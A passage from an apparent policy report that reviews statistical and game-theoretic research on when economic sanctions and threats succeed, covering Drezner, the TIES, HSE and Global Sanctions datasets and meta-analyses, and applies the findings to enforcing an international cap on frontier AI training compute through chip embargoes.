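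A simplified formula reproduces this pattern. Sanctions cost the target C_T and the sender C_S, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how much each government cares about the other's gains and losses. At k = 0.8, a government counts a dollar that its opponent loses as 80 cents gained. The sender would rather impose sanctions than back down if k × C_T is greater than C_S. A target that concedes something worth x loses x and also minds that the sender has gained it, so the most it will concede is (C_T − k × C_S) / (1 + k). The table uses invented numbers and sets C_T at 10 units.

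| Cost to the sender | Between allies (k = 0.2) | Between adversaries (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sender threatens; target concedes up to 8.2 | Sender threatens; target concedes up to 5.1 |
| 4 | Sender does not threaten | Sender threatens; target concedes up to 3.8 |

Drezner tested the theory on Russia's pressure on the 14 other former Soviet republics in the 1990s. Russia coerced its adversaries more often and at greater cost to itself, but its allies conceded far more. Its pressure on Belarus and the Central Asian states was much quieter than its public campaigns against Ukraine and the Baltic states.

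Other researchers have not reliably found that allies concede more. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, list studies that agree with Drezner, studies that find no difference, and two that find allies less likely to give way. Selection could explain some of the disagreement. If allies usually yield to a private threat, the allies that end up under sanctions are the stubborn ones. Drezner points out that both governments have reasons to keep these threats and concessions secret. But this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because its best evidence would be cases that stayed secret.

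A compute limit differs from most of the demands in these studies because it would also bind the states demanding it. When Russia won a concession from Ukraine, it gained at Ukraine's expense. If the United States and China both stopped training above a cap, neither would gain a lead from the other's restraint, so the fear of strengthening a rival would be a weaker reason to refuse. That advantage disappears if one side suspects that the other has a hidden programme or a large stock of better models trained before the cap.

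Drezner concedes that he treated expectations of conflict as fixed, although a sanctions dispute may create them. An ally threatened over its data centres, under a treaty that also allows sabotage, might start to bargain like an adversary. He advises senders to threaten the most damaging sanctions as early as possible, because delay gives the target time to adapt. He also advises them to demand less of states that expect more conflict, which a coalition with a single worldwide cap could not easily do.

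### When the sender's firms have the leverage

The harm a sanction does depends partly on how carefully the sender's companies obey it, though these models assume that the sender's government decides how much harm to inflict. Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, model a government that has to choose whether to enforce its sanctions law. If its firms sell little in the target's market, banning their sales does little harm to anyone. If they dominate the market, a ban would hurt the target badly, but the firms could lose their customers to foreign competitors, which gives the government a reason not to enforce it. Bapat and Kwon conclude that sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sender's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market.

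If enforcement weakened exactly as fast as market share grew, the damage would equal the share multiplied by one minus the share. That is 0.09 at a share of 10%, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 90%. The real relationship will be less neat, but the example shows how trading too much with a target can limit the damage a sender does, just as trading too little can.

The model also produces a selection effect. A target that expects real damage concedes to the threat, so senders impose sanctions mainly where their share is too small to matter or too large for them to enforce the ban.

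AI hardware is near the upper end of that range, since a few companies supply most of it and their home governments would be restricting sales. But the argument depends on competitors being ready to take the customers. ASML has no competitor in the most advanced lithography machines, so under an embargo it would lose sales without anyone else gaining them, at least until the holdout had paid for a supplier of its own. Chipmakers are more likely to lose sales to competitors, because a buyer can still train a model on second-best chips if it has enough of them. A coalition adds more governments that might tolerate violations. Drezner (2000) argues that enforcement problems undermine multilateral sanctions more than bargaining disagreements do.

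Firms in the target country adapt too. Morgan and Kobayashi give the example of a sender that cancels $3 million a year of trade. The affected companies look for other suppliers and customers or move into other business, so the true cost may be closer to a one-time expense than to the loss of $3 million every year until the sanctions end, which most models assume. Once the target has adapted, an offer to lift the sanctions is worth very little to it. Such a target would have preferred conceding at the start to suffering any sanctions, but now it prefers to hold out. Morgan and Miers left this kind of target out of their model as too peculiar. Morgan and Kobayashi suspect it is common, because a target may doubt that the sender will enforce the sanctions and refuse the sender's demand while it waits to find out.

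A holdout that had built its own chip factories under an embargo would be a target of this kind. But until its factories caught up, the embargo would keep imposing costs, because the holdout's existing chips would wear out and foreign chips would improve. The coalition would have the most to offer during those years.

### A state that expects a decisive lead

The concession inequality can be applied to a government that is already training frontier models. All the numbers in this example are invented. The state has a national income of $1 trillion a year. Its leaders put a probability q on gaining a decisive lead over other countries if they continue, and they value that lead at W = $20 trillion, or twenty years' income. They think that backing down would cost them R = $100 billion in later disputes. The disputed policy is then worth q × W, and the state gives way only if

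q < (C_T − R) / W

Sanctions that took 5% of national income every year for ten years would cost the target $500 billion. Few of the targets in Pape's recount lost as much. At that cost, the break-even value of q, the chance of a decisive lead, is 2%, so a government that put its chance at 5% would keep training. A loss on the scale of Iraq's, 48% of income for five years, would come to $2.4 trillion and raise the break-even value to 11.5%. No trade loss in the historical record would be enough to stop a government that put its chance higher than that.

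The result depends heavily on W. If the leaders thought a lead was worth only two years' income, sanctions costing $500 billion would work at any q below 20%. Nobody can measure W. Leaders who doubt that AI can deliver a decisive lead would set it low, though the coalition's own warnings about the technology would encourage them to raise it.

In the war in Ukraine, the stakes seem to exceed any economic cost. According to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, almost all scholars expected in 2022 that sanctions would seriously hurt Russia's economy but would not make it leave Ukraine. When the United States and its allies sanctioned Iraq in 1990, scholars disagreed about whether it would withdraw from Kuwait.

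The state's other beliefs can change the result as much as the sanctions do. The next table shows the smallest sanctions cost that would make the state stop, with q set at 10% unless the table gives another figure.

| What the leaders believe | Value of continuing | Sanctions must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| They have a 10% chance of a decisive lead | $2.0 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| They also see a 4% chance that their own training causes a disaster costing $50 trillion | $0 | $0.1 trillion |
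| Rivals will keep training, and stopping would add 10 points to the chance of a rival's lead, which would cost $20 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Rivals will stop, nobody can check, and a lone cheat has a 20% chance of a lead | $4.0 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Rivals will stop, and inspections and chip controls cut a cheat's chance to 1% | $0.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion |

The more a state's leaders fear the technology, the smaller the sanctions needed to make it stop. If they put the risk of disaster at 4%, sanctions costing the state $500 billion are more than enough. At 3%, the state would need to lose over $600 billion, so the same sanctions fail. But only disasters that the state would prevent by stopping count toward this risk. If its leaders think a rival will cause the same disaster anyway, stopping makes them little safer and they may as well race.

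If a state expects its rivals to stop, it no longer has to train in self-defence, but a secret programme becomes more attractive because it would face no competition. In the table, these two effects cancel exactly until someone can verify that the rivals have stopped and make cheating unlikely to succeed. Among the rows where the state does not fear disaster, ordinary sanctions are enough only in the last, mainly because inspections and chip controls reduce q. A chip embargo therefore affects both sides of the inequality, since it adds a little to the cost of holding out and can greatly reduce what the state expects to gain.

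### What would count against the models

Drezner says the selection-effect argument would be wrong if cases that ended with a threat succeeded no more often than cases in which the sender imposed sanctions. His own figures for American trade, labour and environmental disputes supported the argument. Evidence that adversaries regularly conceded as much as allies under similar costs would weaken his theory of conflict expectations, and the mixed findings on allies already cast some doubt on it.

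Morgan and Kobayashi tested finer predictions, using a dataset called TIES that records threats as well as imposed sanctions. If governments bargain as the Morgan and Miers model describes, threats should work better when the issue matters more to the sender, because the target expects the sender to follow through. In the data, they worked less well. The model also implies that senders should impose sanctions less often when the target faces heavy costs, since a target that refuses to give in despite those costs is probably tough, but senders imposed them more often. Threats did work better when sanctions would cost the sender little, as the model predicts, but this result lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for other factors. They found no reliable support for the remaining three predictions.

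Morgan and Kobayashi used crude yes-or-no measures and inferred how much a government cared from the type of issue in dispute. They still do not blame the data for their results, and conclude that senders and targets take little notice of each other once sanctions are in place. Their results weaken the explanation for why threats matter, though they do not overturn the broader finding that threats do matter. They also weaken any confident forecast based on how a holdout would read a coalition's resolve.

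The concession inequality itself is harder to refute. Nobody observes V or R directly, so an analyst can explain any refusal afterwards by saying the target must have cared a great deal. To test the inequality, researchers would have to estimate the target's stakes before the outcome was known, or find records of what its leaders thought at the time.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although sanctions hurt some people and benefit others. Exporters lose sales, businesses that make substitutes for imports gain them, and a ruler can use the resulting shortages to reward supporters. Slobodan Milošević gave scarce goods to friendly companies in Serbia during the UN embargo. Pressure on the people around a ruler may work better. In Haiti, the military regime was willing to negotiate only after the United States stopped the armed forces from buying oil or weapons abroad.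 If a holdout state faced a chip embargo, its domestic chip industry would gain protected customers and public money. The industry would have good reason to lobby against signing, and its influence would grow the longer the embargo lasted.

Drezner doubts that domestic politics pushes outcomes in one direction overall. A weak government may give in to survive, or it may depend so heavily on hardliners that it cannot do so.

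Leaders can also misjudge the odds. Morgan and Miers let the sender be uncertain about the target, but they assume both sides know the true odds. A government that overrated its own laboratories, or thought the coalition was bluffing, could hold out when conceding would have served it better. In the example above, an error of a few percentage points in q is enough to cause this.

Most of these models leave out the companies that train AI. *When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work?* (2019), a review of the research, criticises the bargaining approach for giving limited insight into measures against non-state actors. A government might decide to sign and then fail to stop a powerful AI company, or the company might move its researchers to another country that hasn't signed before the government decides.

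## Data that include threats

If the bargaining models are right, most governments that give in do so before any sanction begins. Testing this requires records of threats that the sender never had to carry out, and the HSE dataset has very few. Only five cases in its 1990 edition ended at the threat stage, and Elliott told Drezner by email that the team had missed many others.

### Drezner's test

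Governments mostly keep threats over security secret, so Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* examines disputes in which American law makes the threat a formal, public step. He pooled 195 cases that he and other scholars had already studied for other purposes. In 86 of them, from 1975 to 1994, the United States used Section 301 of its trade law, which allows it to retaliate against foreign trade barriers. In 33, it threatened to withdraw tariff preferences from developing countries over labour standards. The other 76, from the mid-1970s on, concerned environmental rules. A concession counted as significant only if the target carried it out, and as nominal if a government passed the law the United States wanted and then ignored it.

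| Dispute | Significant concessions where the dispute ended with the threat | Significant concessions where sanctions followed | Concessions to the threat, out of all threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 40 of 86 (47%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 35 of 76 (46%) |
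| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 90 of 195 (46%) |

Drezner compares the 67% with the 42%. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but the gap for trade disputes alone is not quite significant even at the 10% level.

But this comparison makes threats look more effective than they are. When a threat fails and the sender imposes sanctions, the case is counted under sanctions instead, so the threat group includes every successful threat but only some of the failed ones. Suppose that any target has a 40% chance of conceding to a threat, and the same chance of conceding to sanctions if they follow. Of 100 threats, 40 succeed. The sender imposes sanctions on half of the 60 targets that refuse, and 12 of those 30 concede. Drezner's method would then report a success rate of 57% for threats (40 of 70) and 40% for sanctions, even though the two are equally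 effective.

The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing successful threats by all threats made. By this measure, threats worked 46% of the time, only a little more often than sanctions. A substantial gap remains in trade and labour disputes, where just 5 of the 22 imposed sanctions worked. In environmental disputes, sanctions did slightly better than threats. Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected those cases, found that many targets gave way within days of being sanctioned, once they realised the United States was not bluffing.

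The selection effect remains after the correction. The United States won a significant concession in 115 of the 195 disputes, or 59%, but a researcher who looked only at the 60 imposed sanctions would put the success rate of American pressure at 42%.

Pape would not count most of these disputes as sanctions cases, because the stakes were commercial. Drezner replies that telling a state to rewrite its domestic laws is a political demand. He adds that at least six statistical studies of security cases had found no sign that military force helped to produce concessions, so the absence of force from trade disputes should matter little. A US demand that a small state pass and enforce rules on AI training would closely resemble these 195 disputes, but a demand that a rival stop building frontier systems would have little in common with them.

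Drezner mentions some threats over security that worked. In 1990 the United States tied a trade agreement to Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to intervene militarily in Lithuania, and in 2001 it got Yugoslavia to arrest Milošević by threatening to withdraw aid. Nobody knows how many similar threats failed in private.

### How TIES counts cases

The TIES dataset was built to record threats on a much larger scale. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its current version, which has 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases (60%) and only threatened them in the other 567 (40%).

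The team searched news archives, including Lexis-Nexis, Keesing's Record of World Events and the indexes of the *New York Times* and the London *Times*, for words such as "embargoes" and "asset freezes". Researchers then investigated each candidate case and wrote a summary, which coders used to fill in the variables. For some cases, two or more people did the same work separately so the team could check whether they agreed.

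A case begins when a sender makes a threat, or imposes sanctions without one, to change the target's behaviour. An official's remark, a draft bill or a law with conditions attached can all count as threats. The sender must name the behaviour it objects to but need not specify the penalty. Each case has one target, so an American campaign over the International Criminal Court counts as 71 cases. The case ends when the target satisfies the sender, or when the sender lifts the sanctions or drops the threat. If a threat disappears from the news, the coders close the case one year after the last report.

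Trade is the only issue in 672 cases, or 48%. Unlike Hufbauer and colleagues, Morgan and colleagues include such disputes because anyone who disagrees can remove them. The United States is the main sender in just over 48% of all cases, and Canada is second with 8%. Morgan's team hired assistants who could read sources in other languages but concedes that its searches may still be biased towards American cases.

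TIES cases are also short. Among those with a known end date, the average length is 2.43 years, compared with 6.4 years in the HSE dataset, and 49% end within a year. Only 41 lasted longer than about nine years. These figures may be less encouraging than they look for a coalition that needs a holdout to stop training soon, because the average leaves out cases that were still going on and, under the one-year rule, counts a threat that a government made once and forgot as lasting exactly one year.

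### Why one dataset yields 27% and 56%

Morgan and colleagues know the final outcome of 1,024 cases. The other 388 were ongoing or had outcomes the team could not determine. They report success rates under three definitions, calculating each rate first with the 388 counted as failures and then with them excluded.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
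|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives way, partly or fully | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gives way, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56% |
| Coders score the outcome as better for the sender than for the target | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

Removing the 388 unresolved cases raises the strictest rate from 27.2% to 37.5%, and then counting the 192 negotiated settlements as successes raises it to 56%. Both increases come from how the cases are counted rather than from any difference in what governments did.

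Counting every unresolved case as a failure gives a lower bound on the success rate. Excluding these cases amounts to assuming that they will succeed as often as the rest. That is reasonable for a minor trade dispute whose ending no newspaper reported, but too generous for an embargo that has gone on for decades without result. The true rate for the whole dataset probably lies between the two figures.

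Settlements are harder to judge because the sender has usually made concessions too. In a tariff dispute, a compromise may be all the sender wanted. If a holdout state settled by admitting inspectors while still training above the cap, it would have made a real concession, but the coalition would still face the danger it set out to prevent. The strict definition therefore suits a compute limit better, though it too counts partial concessions.

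The third definition relies on the coders' impressions. Coders scored how well each side had done on a ten-point scale. Their scores varied a good deal, so one coder might give the sender 8 and the target 6 while another gave them 4 and 3. But they agreed about which side had come out ahead, so Morgan and colleagues use only that comparison. A sender can come out ahead of a badly damaged target without getting much of what it asked for.

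Felbermayr and colleagues, citing the first version of TIES, write that targets change their policies in over half of all cases once threats are included. In the 2014 version, only the most generous combination of counting choices gives a rate above half. If settlements count as successes and unresolved cases as failures, adding threat-only cases raises the success rate only from 37% (314 of 845 imposed sanctions) to 41%. Most of the gap between "a third" and "over half" comes from how settlements and unresolved cases are counted.

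### Successes before and after imposition

Of the 576 successes, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after the sender had imposed sanctions. That is 46% of the 567 threat-only cases and 37% of the 845 imposed ones. Comparing these rates has the same flaw as Drezner's comparison, because many of the 845 began with a threat that failed.

A fair success rate for threats would divide 262 by the number of cases that included a threat. That number is between 567, if no sanction followed a threat, and 1,412, if every sanction did, so the rate is between 19% and 46%. The number must be below 1,412 because some senders imposed sanctions without warning. TIES records whether each case included a threat, so a researcher with the data can work out the exact number. The rate would still depend on how many of the 388 unresolved cases stopped at the threat stage.

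Even corrected success rates for threats and imposed sanctions would not be directly comparable, because sanctions are often imposed on targets that have already defied a threat. If threats worked 30% of the time and sanctions 37%, that alone would not mean a coalition should skip the threat.

The TIES data count against a strong version of the selection argument, which predicts that most successes come before sanctions are imposed. Only 45% of successes in TIES came before imposition, compared with 78% in Drezner's American disputes. TIES may have missed threats that worked quietly, and formal American procedures may give targets an unusually clear warning. Even so, imposed sanctions produced more than half of the successes recorded in TIES, so a coalition should not assume that a holdout that has ignored a threat will also ignore the sanctions.

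Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, used TIES to study when threats work better than imposed sanctions. They used news coverage of each threat to estimate the target's expected losses, and the closeness of the two states in the global network of formal alliances to estimate how well the target could read the sender's intentions. Both threats and imposed sanctions succeeded more often when the target expected heavy losses, so such losses gave threats no particular advantage. Threats did have an advantage when the two states were close in the alliance network and when the sender was a democracy, whose leaders lose support at home if they make empty threats.

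These results suggest that a US threat against an ally with large data centres would be relatively likely to work. They are less encouraging for a treaty led jointly by the United States and China, because China's leaders do not face voters and a country that refuses to join might have close ties to only one of the two.

A public threat can also weaken a later embargo. Djankov and Su (2024), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, describe a 2019 study by Afesorgbor, who found that trade between sender and target falls once sanctions begin but rises while they are only threatened, because firms stockpile. Advanced chips are small, valuable and easy to store, so a holdout that expected an embargo in six months would have a strong reason to stockpile them. Stockpiling delays the effect of an ordinary sanction, but under a compute limit it could supply the hardware for the training run the coalition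 wanted to prevent. The coalition might therefore have to stop chip sales before making any public threat.

### The newer collections

TIES stops in 2005, before many of the financial sanctions that governments now use. Two later collections cover more recent years.

| Dataset | Cases | Years | Threats without sanctions | Senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, 2007 edition | 174 | 1914–2000 | Very few | Any |
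| TIES, 2014 version | 1,412 | 1945–2005 | 567 | Any |
| Global Sanctions Data Base, release 5 | 1,794 | 1950–2025 | None | Any |
| EUSANCT | 326 | 1989–2015 | Included | EU, UN and US |

The Global Sanctions Data Base is the largest sanctions dataset. For its fifth release, the team added 283 cases to the 1,547 in the fourth and removed 36 by dropping them or merging them into others. It leaves out unofficial boycotts, which China has often used, and trade retaliation authorised by the World Trade Organization, which TIES includes.

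Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that a case generally corresponds to a separate official document, such as an American executive order, or to media reports of a sanction. They warn that a rise in the number of cases does not mean a proportional rise in economic impact. It also does not mean a proportional rise in evidence. The team counted 25 new sanctions regimes against Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. If Russia never withdraws, one government's refusal could appear in the statistics as many separate failures.

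For each aim that the sender declared, the coders record total success, partial success, a negotiated settlement, failure, or a sanction still in place. They rely on public documents and the sender's own announcements. They do not score how much the sanctions contributed to the outcome, which Pape disputed with Hufbauer and colleagues, so users have to judge that themselves. A government that wants to end an old embargo has a motive to announce that it worked, and Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about such announcements.

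Defending human rights is the most common aim, with 455 cases. By Felbermayr and colleagues' rough figures, 40% of these ended in total or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure, and 40% are still in place. About two thirds of the cases that have ended therefore count as successes. Djankov and Su used a measure that does not depend on official announcements. They took human rights sanctions from 1993 to 2022 in an earlier release of the same database and compared them with an independent index of civil liberties. Scores were slightly lower in countries under sanctions, and they concluded that such sanctions tend to fail. Their comparison is a weak test, because senders often act when repression is getting worse, but it gives a reason to distrust the two-thirds figure.

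The database's one result on deterrence is that sanctions meant to prevent a war succeed more often than those meant to end one. This fits the idea that deterrence is easier than compellence, though some of the prevented wars might not have happened even without sanctions.

EUSANCT is a narrower dataset that includes both threats and sanctions. Weber and Schneider (2022) built it for *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US* by merging, correcting and updating older datasets, including HSE and TIES, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. They find that sanctions were no more successful overall by 2015 than in 1989, and that the EU and the UN appear to succeed more often than the United States, which uses sanctions most.

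The success rate has stayed near a third as newer cases have been added. Djankov and Su cite a 2023 review, co-written by Morgan, that puts the average for imposed sanctions at about that level. *The global sanctions data base* (2020), the first article on the database of that name, reported that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. Success in the most recent years can hardly be measured yet, because 95% of the sanctions imposed in the 2020s were still in place when Felbermayr and colleagues counted.

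The same gap distorts figures on how long sanctions last. Sanctions from the 2010s that have ended lasted 2.7 years on average, compared with more than 13 years for those from the 1950s. But the 2010s average does not yet include sanctions that are still in force, such as one imposed in 2015 that will take 20 years to end.

### Threats that nobody has to voice

TIES records only threats public enough to appear in the news or in legislation. Morgan and colleagues point out that in one sense the United States has a standing threat against every state, since any state can expect sanctions if it explodes a nuclear device or sponsors terrorists. They left these threats out because most are irrelevant to the states concerned, and counting them all would make threats look far more effective than they are. When a law sets a standing condition, a state that met the condition when the law passed enters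 the data only if it later violates it.

Suppose a treaty threatens 50 non-member states with sanctions if they train a model above a compute cap. Five do so, and one of them stops when the sanctions begin. The treaty worked on 46 states if all 50 had wanted to train such a model, but on only one if the other 45 never wanted to. Either way, TIES would record five cases and one success, a rate of 20%.

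Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that implicit threats may work even better than explicit ones, and they see possible evidence of this in which sanctions were imposed. Since the 1990s, states have been more likely to sanction countries much smaller than themselves, but before the 1970s they were not. They suggest that large states used to get their way with small ones by threats alone, so the sanctions they imposed were mostly between states of similar size. As world trade opened up, small states found other partners and threats became less effective. This is an inference from missing cases, and other changes since the 1970s could explain the pattern. If it is right, threats over chips could work more like threats did before the 1970s, because a small state has almost nowhere else to go if the few firms that make advanced processors refuse to supply it.

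Most of a compute limit's effect on small states would probably go unrecorded in this way. The founders could roughly estimate it by finding out, before the treaty took effect, which governments had budgets, sites or chip orders for a run above the cap, and then checking how many of those plans went ahead.

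## Statistical studies of what makes targets give way

The overall success rate for sanctions combines targets as different as Nepal and the Soviet Union. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to identify which features of a target and of the coalition facing it make the target more likely to give way. Most use the HSE or TIES datasets, so dozens of studies rely on largely the same cases.

### Friends and adversaries

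Hufbauer and colleagues rate relations between sender and target before each episode as cordial, neutral or antagonistic. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cordial cases, 33% of neutral ones and 19% of antagonistic ones. The book gives only percentages, but the counts below follow from those percentages and the totals for each goal.

| Sender's goal | Cordial | Neutral | Antagonistic |
|---|---|---|---|
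| Modest policy change | 8 of 16 (50%) | 13 of 19 (68%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Regime change | 16 of 35 (46%) | 7 of 32 (22%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Disrupting military adventures | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Military impairment | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Other major policy change | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| All goals | 32 of 69 (46%) | 29 of 87 (33%) | 9 of 48 (19%) |

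The team's explanation, like Drezner's, is that the sender's friends have more trade and aid to lose and worry less that a concession will weaken them in later disputes. These friends are also less likely to accept help from the sender's opponents.

Many of these cells contain only a few cases. If one of the seven adversaries facing a demand for major policy change had given way, the rate would be 14% instead of zero. Sanctions against adversaries succeeded unusually often in the row for military impairment, mostly because that row includes enemies the sender was fighting. Seven of the nine successes against adversaries involved military force or the threat of it, including the two world wars and the air strikes on Libya. The two successes against friends in the same row are almost certainly the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear cases.

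A coalition that demanded a training cap from a rival frontier power would fall in the right-hand column, in the row for either military impairment or major policy change. Those two cells have almost no entries in which force was not used.

### What a regression adds

Friendly targets differ from hostile ones in many ways besides friendliness. A regression estimates how success varies with one factor, with the others held fixed. The 2007 edition of the HSE study includes regressions on 184 observations. The team left out threats never carried out, cases with missing data, and the three observations on Iraq after 1990, whose economic losses were far larger than any other target's.

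The regressions use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 34% means odds of about 0.52. Doubling the odds raises that rate to 51%, not 68%. A result in the table is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time.

| Factor | Simple comparison | Regression multiplies the odds of success by | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
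| Modest goal | 51% success, against 30% for other goals | 4.0 | Yes |
| Target's political system | Autocracy 28%, mixed 34%, democracy 47% | 2.0 for each step towards democracy | Yes |
| Cost to the target | 3.3% of gross national product (GNP) in successes, 1.6% in failures | 1.2 for each extra 1% of GNP | Yes |
| Relations with the sender | Antagonistic 19%, neutral 33%, cordial 46% | 1.6 for each step towards cordial | Only at the looser 10% level |
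| Share of the target's trade that is with the sender | 33% in successes, 29% in failures | 1.01 for each percentage point | No |

On these figures, a sanction that cost the target four more percentage points of GNP would double the odds of success. Few sanctions do that much damage, and an embargo on AI chips alone would do very little. The estimate also somewhat overstates the effect of economic damage because it leaves out Iraq, which resisted two of the three demands made on it. Pape's test, which counted doubtful cases as successes, also favors economic damage as an explanation, but its result for the hardest-hit targets rests on just two concessions, by Nepal and Lesotho.

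Warm relations between sender and target predict success less well than the simple comparison suggests. In the team's separate regressions, they were linked to a higher score for the contribution of sanctions, but had almost no link to whether the sender got what it wanted. Adversaries that backed down were usually under military pressure as well, so the coders gave the sanctions less credit. The difference between friends and adversaries is therefore likely to matter more to a coalition that has ruled out force than to one that keeps it in reserve.

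The result for democracy holds for the combined score but disappears for each of the two marks once the regression controls for the target's region. For the goals most like a training cap, the simple success rates follow no consistent pattern across regime types. Senders seeking major policy change succeeded against 9% of autocracies, 67% of mixed regimes and 29% of democracies, while those seeking military impairment succeeded against 37% of autocracies and no democracies.

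In the simple counts, success rates varied somewhat by type of sanction. Senders that combined financial, export and import sanctions succeeded in 25 of 62 cases (40%), those that used only financial sanctions in 19 of 53 (36%), and those that used only trade controls in 10 of 40 (25%). But financial sanctions mostly meant cutting aid to weak and friendly governments, and their advantage was not statistically significant in the regression.

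Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions had similar results whether the sender's economy was more or less than ten times as large as the target's. The typical sender's economy was about 105 times as large. Hardly any sender faced a larger economy, so this finding does not show that a coalition of middle powers could succeed against a superpower.

Overall, the regressions explain only a small part of the difference between success and failure. The team concludes that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a given sanction will work.

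### Why successful sanctions are short

In the HSE dataset, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. When the goal was major policy change, the averages were 3.7 and 9.8 years. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that senders should impose the harshest sanctions at once, because a target given time can find new suppliers and allies and rally its public. The middle-powers plan goes against this advice, since it would raise penalties on a holdout in agreed steps.

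The figures on duration are poor evidence for that advice. Suppose that 5% of the targets still under sanctions give way each year, however long the sanctions have lasted, and that senders always give up after ten years. About 40% of the sanctions would succeed, after five years on average, and the rest would fail after ten. Successful sanctions would last half as long as failed ones even though sanctions did not become less effective over time.

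The gap is also partly due to friendly targets, since episodes between friends lasted four years on average, against more than eight for the rest. Duration also measures how long the whole episode lasted, not how fast the sender imposed its sanctions. A sudden, severe embargo and a slow, mild one would look the same if both ended after three years. These averages therefore cannot test the argument for imposing severe sanctions early, and the team did not include duration in its regressions. The argument may still be right, especially for chips, which a holdout can stockpile, but it has to rest on reasoning about how targets adapt.

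### Pooling 37 studies

Published studies disagree about even the most familiar factors. In *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, Demena and van Bergeijk (2025) combined 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018, treating each as a data point to examine why the estimates differ. They looked at trade between sender and target before the sanctions, prior relations, and duration.

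It can also detect publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to leave results unpublished when they show no effect. Without this bias, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the precise ones. If they lean towards large effects, some results showing little or no effect are probably missing. By a common rule of thumb, a score below 1 on this test means modest bias and a score between 1 and 2 means substantial bias.

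| Factor | Estimates | Simple average | Corrected effect | Publication bias (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade linkage | 174 | −0.203 | 0.111 | 0.35 |
| Prior relations | 83 | 0.400 | 0.695 | 1.37 |
| Duration | 77 | −0.440 | −0.012 | 0.34 |

A positive coefficient means sanctions succeed more often as the factor increases. Most of the original studies used the same kind of regression as the HSE team, in which a coefficient of 0.695 doubles the odds of success. If the unit is one step on the scale from antagonistic to cordial, moving up a step would raise a 34% chance of success to 51%, or a 19% chance to 32%.

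The corrected effect of duration is statistically significant, meaning it is probably not exactly zero, but it is very small. If the unit is a year, ten more years of sanctions would lower a 34% chance of success to about 31%. Demena and van Bergeijk take the result as support for swift and unexpected sanctions, but the effect is too small to matter to a government choosing between a quick embargo and a gradual one.

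Readers can use only the sign of the trade effect, not its size, because the studies measure trade in different units. Some use the sender's share of the target's trade and others use the volume of trade. If the coefficient of 0.111 is for one percentage point of trade share, ten more points would triple the odds that the target gives way. If it is for the whole range from no trade to all trade, the odds would be only 12% higher for a sender with all of the target's trade than for one with none.

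The corrected figures are predictions for an imaginary study with a particular design, which uses HSE data and appears in a leading journal. They reflect those choices as well as the removal of the bias, so the effect of relations can grow after correction even though the bias exaggerates it.

The choice of dataset matters a great deal. Demena and van Bergeijk report that TIES produces lower estimates than HSE for all three factors. Their coefficients imply that the same hypothetical study done with TIES data would give about −0.97 for prior relations and −0.08 for trade, so both effects would change sign. The figure for relations is uncertain because only about eight of the 83 estimates come from TIES. Still, the best-known advice in the field, that sanctions work better against friends, depends heavily on one dataset.

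### Trying every combination of factors

Researchers also get different answers because they control for different factors. Bapat and colleagues addressed this by running a regression on each of the 262,143 possible combinations of 18 factors from the literature. They used the first version of TIES, which covers 1971 to 2000, and counted negotiated settlements as successes. They analysed 842 cases together, then 664 threats and 510 imposed sanctions separately.

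Only two factors were reliably linked to success in all three analyses. Sanctions worked more often when the cost to the target was major or severe, and when an international institution was involved. Both links stayed significant whatever other variables were in the regression.

Another seven factors each had the same sign in nearly every regression on the full set of cases, but were statistically significant in only about half. Senders did better when they offered inducements, when they were democracies, when the dispute covered several issues and when the target depended on trade with them. They did worse against democratic targets, on issues such as weapons proliferation or human rights, and when they used export restrictions. The other nine factors had no consistent effect. They included an alliance between sender and target, a history of rivalry, the balance of power, the target's instability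 and the number of senders.

The result for alliances does not quite contradict the HSE figures, because an alliance treaty is a cruder measure than a historian's judgement of how warm relations were. The result for democracies does contradict them, since HSE found that democratic targets give way more often and TIES found that they give way less often. One possible reason is that TIES contains hundreds of trade disputes in which Japan, South Korea or European states were protecting their own industries. A coalition should therefore not expect a democratic ally with large data centres to give way easily just because it is a democracy.

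The evidence on cost is stronger because two different methods give the same result. HSE estimated cost from trade and finance figures, while TIES coders judged it from written summaries of each case. The coders may have rated the damage higher when they knew that the target had given in, but the HSE estimates are less prone to that bias. The main gap in the evidence is at the highest costs, where many of the cases involve wars or invasions and Iraq is the only target to have lost nearly half its income.

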